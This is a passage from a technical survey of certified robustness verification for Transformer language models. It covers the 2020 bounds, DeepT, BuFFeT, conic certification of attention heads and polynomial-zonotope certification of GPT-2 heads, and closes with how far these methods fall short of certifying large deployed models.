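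Shi and colleagues also had to change the networks to make them certifiable. Transformers use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The verifier's lower bound on the squared difference between an entry and the average is zero whenever that difference could be positive or negative. The standard deviation may then appear to be almost zero, which makes the quotient very large. Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division. The ordinary accuracy of a one-layer Transformer on Yelp hardly changed, falling from 91.7% to 91.5%, while the average certified radius rose from 0.13% to 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word.

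They did not attempt BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

### Radii and important words

Ko and colleagues had suggested that small certified radii mark important words, but they had little independent evidence. Shi and colleagues tested this idea using SST's sentiment labels for individual words, which range from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). They measured a word's importance as the distance of its label from the neutral value, 2, and ran the test with a one-layer Transformer on 100 sentences.

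The words with the smallest certified radii, relative to the length of their vectors, had an average importance of 0.57, compared with 0.47 for the words with the largest gradients and 0.45 for those with the nearest harmful replacement. The words that each method ranked as least important averaged 0.01, 0.40 and 0.24, respectively.

This is better evidence than the LSTM examples, because every word in a Transformer passes through the same number of layers, whatever its position. But the test covers only one-layer networks, where the bounds are tightest.

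### Principle and cost

Ryou and colleagues claimed in 2020 that Prover's method of finding planes would extend to Transformers. In principle it does, since the same steps work for a product or a quotient. But with two planes for each product, a single layer of the size above would need over a million linear programs. For plain products, the resulting planes could not have a smaller average gap than those from the formula.

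Exact verification faces a more fundamental obstacle. Softmax contains exponentials, so a question about a Transformer, like one about a sigmoid or tanh network, translates into a statement about real arithmetic with exponentiation. It is an open problem, posed by Tarski, whether an algorithm can decide all such statements.

For a single attention head, however, softmax is not what makes the problem hard. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the worst case is easy to compute if the query is fixed. To see why, let $h_j$ be the number that word $j$ contributes to some chosen output of the head. With a fixed query, $s_j$ and $h_j$ depend only on word $j$. The output is the weighted average $\sum_j e^{s_j}h_j \,/ \sum_j e^{s_j}$, and it can reach a threshold $\lambda$ exactly when

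$$\sum_j \max\; e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \;\ge\; 0,$$

where each maximum covers the permitted versions of word $j$. The verifier can treat the words one at a time and search for the largest $\lambda$ that passes.

This also works for lists of substitute words, since the verifier can repeat the calculation for each possible query word. Ten words with eight substitutes each give 3.5 billion possible sentences, but each threshold requires only $9 \cdot (1 + 9 \cdot 9) = 738$ terms. The shortcut applies only to first-layer heads, because each input vector to a deeper head depends on many words.

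Ataei proves that the problem is NP-hard even for two words if the query and the keys can all vary within boxes. The difficulty comes from the product of query and key. Another theorem shows that when a verifier relaxes one operation at a time, as all the linear methods do, its error includes the sum of the separate worst cases, even when these cannot occur together, as in the example of $xy - xy$.

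Ataei's certificate relaxes the products in an attention head jointly. It was tighter than linear bounds on all 144 heads of the language model GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. However, it only bounds individual heads, not the network's final output.

### Verifiers after 2020

Shi and colleagues derived their bounds by hand for one architecture. The software library auto_LiRPA made this unnecessary for later networks. It treats a network as a graph of basic operations, such as additions, products and exponentials, and uses a rule for each operation to pass linear bounds through the graph. A new architecture needs new rules only for operations the library does not yet cover.

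*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes instead. The variables of an ordinary zonotope are independent of each other, so it represents a set of word vectors as a box. A box suits the $\ell_\infty$ norm but fits an $\ell_2$ ball poorly, because in 256 dimensions the corners of the box around a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ are $16\varepsilon$ from the centre. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes can describe the ball exactly because they include variables that share a limit on their combined $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm.

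DeepT's average certified radius was 28 times as large as that of the best earlier verifier. DeepT also certified Transformers on long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms. Trying all combinations would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

Liu and colleagues returned to planes in 2026. The inequality $(u_x - x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$ gives a second lower plane,

$$xy \;\ge\; u_y\,x + u_x\,y - u_x u_y,$$

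which is tight along the other two edges of the rectangle. Shi and colleagues had found this plane too, but kept only the first because both have the same average gap. The new verifier, BuFFeT, uses the weighted average of the two planes, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each product. Any such average is valid. In the example of $xy - xy$, setting every $\alpha$ to one half gives two horizontal planes at −1, which improves the lower bound on the score from −4 to −2.

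One version of BuFFeT chooses between the two planes by a simple rule, based on the range of the difference between them. As printed, the rule can never prefer either plane, because it compares the sizes of the two ends of this range, which are always $-D$ and $D$, where $D$ is the product of the two range widths. The program probably calculates the range differently, since its results differ from those with the first plane alone. The other version of BuFFeT adjusts all the weights by gradient descent to raise the final margin, as Prover does for LSTMs.

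Liu and colleagues tested ten networks on 140 tasks each, allowing one word to change in the $\ell_1$ norm. With one layer, BuFFeT's radii were close to those of the 2020 verifier. With six layers, they were up to 1.8 times as large with the rule and up to 3.6 times as large with gradient descent. The average times on SST, in seconds, were:

| Network | First plane only | Rule | Gradient descent |
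|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281 |

BuFFeT's largest gain on TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT, was a factor of about 2.7. Its gains grow with depth, as Prover's did when it mixed planes in multi-layer LSTMs. These gains compare one lower bound with another, so they don't measure how far either bound is from the true radius.

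### Keeping the products exact

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the query-key products with polynomial zonotopes instead of planes. Polynomial zonotopes may contain products of the variables. If $x = \xi_1$ and $y = \xi_2$, the product is the term $\xi_1\xi_2$, and in the example $xy - xy$, the two terms cancel to exactly 0. The number of terms grows quickly, so the method keeps the largest ones and encloses the rest in a box.

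The method also uses the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights on three words lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. From the ranges alone, the second weight could equal the first. But the first and third weights total at least 0.7, so the second is at most 0.3, and the first word always gets the most attention.

Zhang and colleagues mainly certify such facts about individual heads. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences, letting every coordinate of every word vector change by up to 0.0005. They proved that one head keeps attending most to the same word in all 60 sentences, but proved this for the other head in only one. These first-layer results rest entirely on calculated bounds.

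The certified results for deeper layers are not proofs in the sense that the other certificates are. To get past the first layer, the method approximates the preceding layers by a linear function and adds a remainder for the error. A formula can bound this remainder, but the experiments estimate it from sampled inputs and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues call all their certified results sound, and an attack on 450 combinations of input and perturbation size found no counterexample, but a sample can miss the largest error, as CLEVER-RNN's sampled gradients did.

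### How large a Transformer can anyone certify?

The largest network among these verifiers' results depends on whether sampled remainders count. If they don't, it is BuFFeT's six-layer Transformer, which has about 9.4 million weights, calculated from its layer sizes and excluding word vectors. By the same count, TinyBERT has about 4.6 million and the three-layer networks of 2020 had about 1.6 million.

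With sampled remainders, the record is much higher. Zhang and colleagues report results for the whole of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and know of no earlier verification of a complete network that large. For GPT-2 medium (355 million), they report a certified rate of 41.1%. Random sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9% of cases, so many cases remain undecided. Each input took about 2,700 seconds. The permitted changes were also tiny. In a calibration for these experiments, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate were only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word.

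Deployed language models are far larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, almost 500 times as many as GPT-2 medium and about 19,000 times as many as BuFFeT's largest network. Several later models are even larger.

Language models also produce output differently from the networks in most of these proofs. POPQORN, the Transformer verifiers of 2020 and BuFFeT all certify classifiers, which give one answer per input. A language model writes a text one token at a time and reads each token back as input for the next. GPT-2 chooses each token from 50,257 possibilities. To certify that a 100-token answer stays the same, a verifier would have to rule out 50,256 alternatives at each step, or about five million in total, compared with one alternative for a sentiment classifier.
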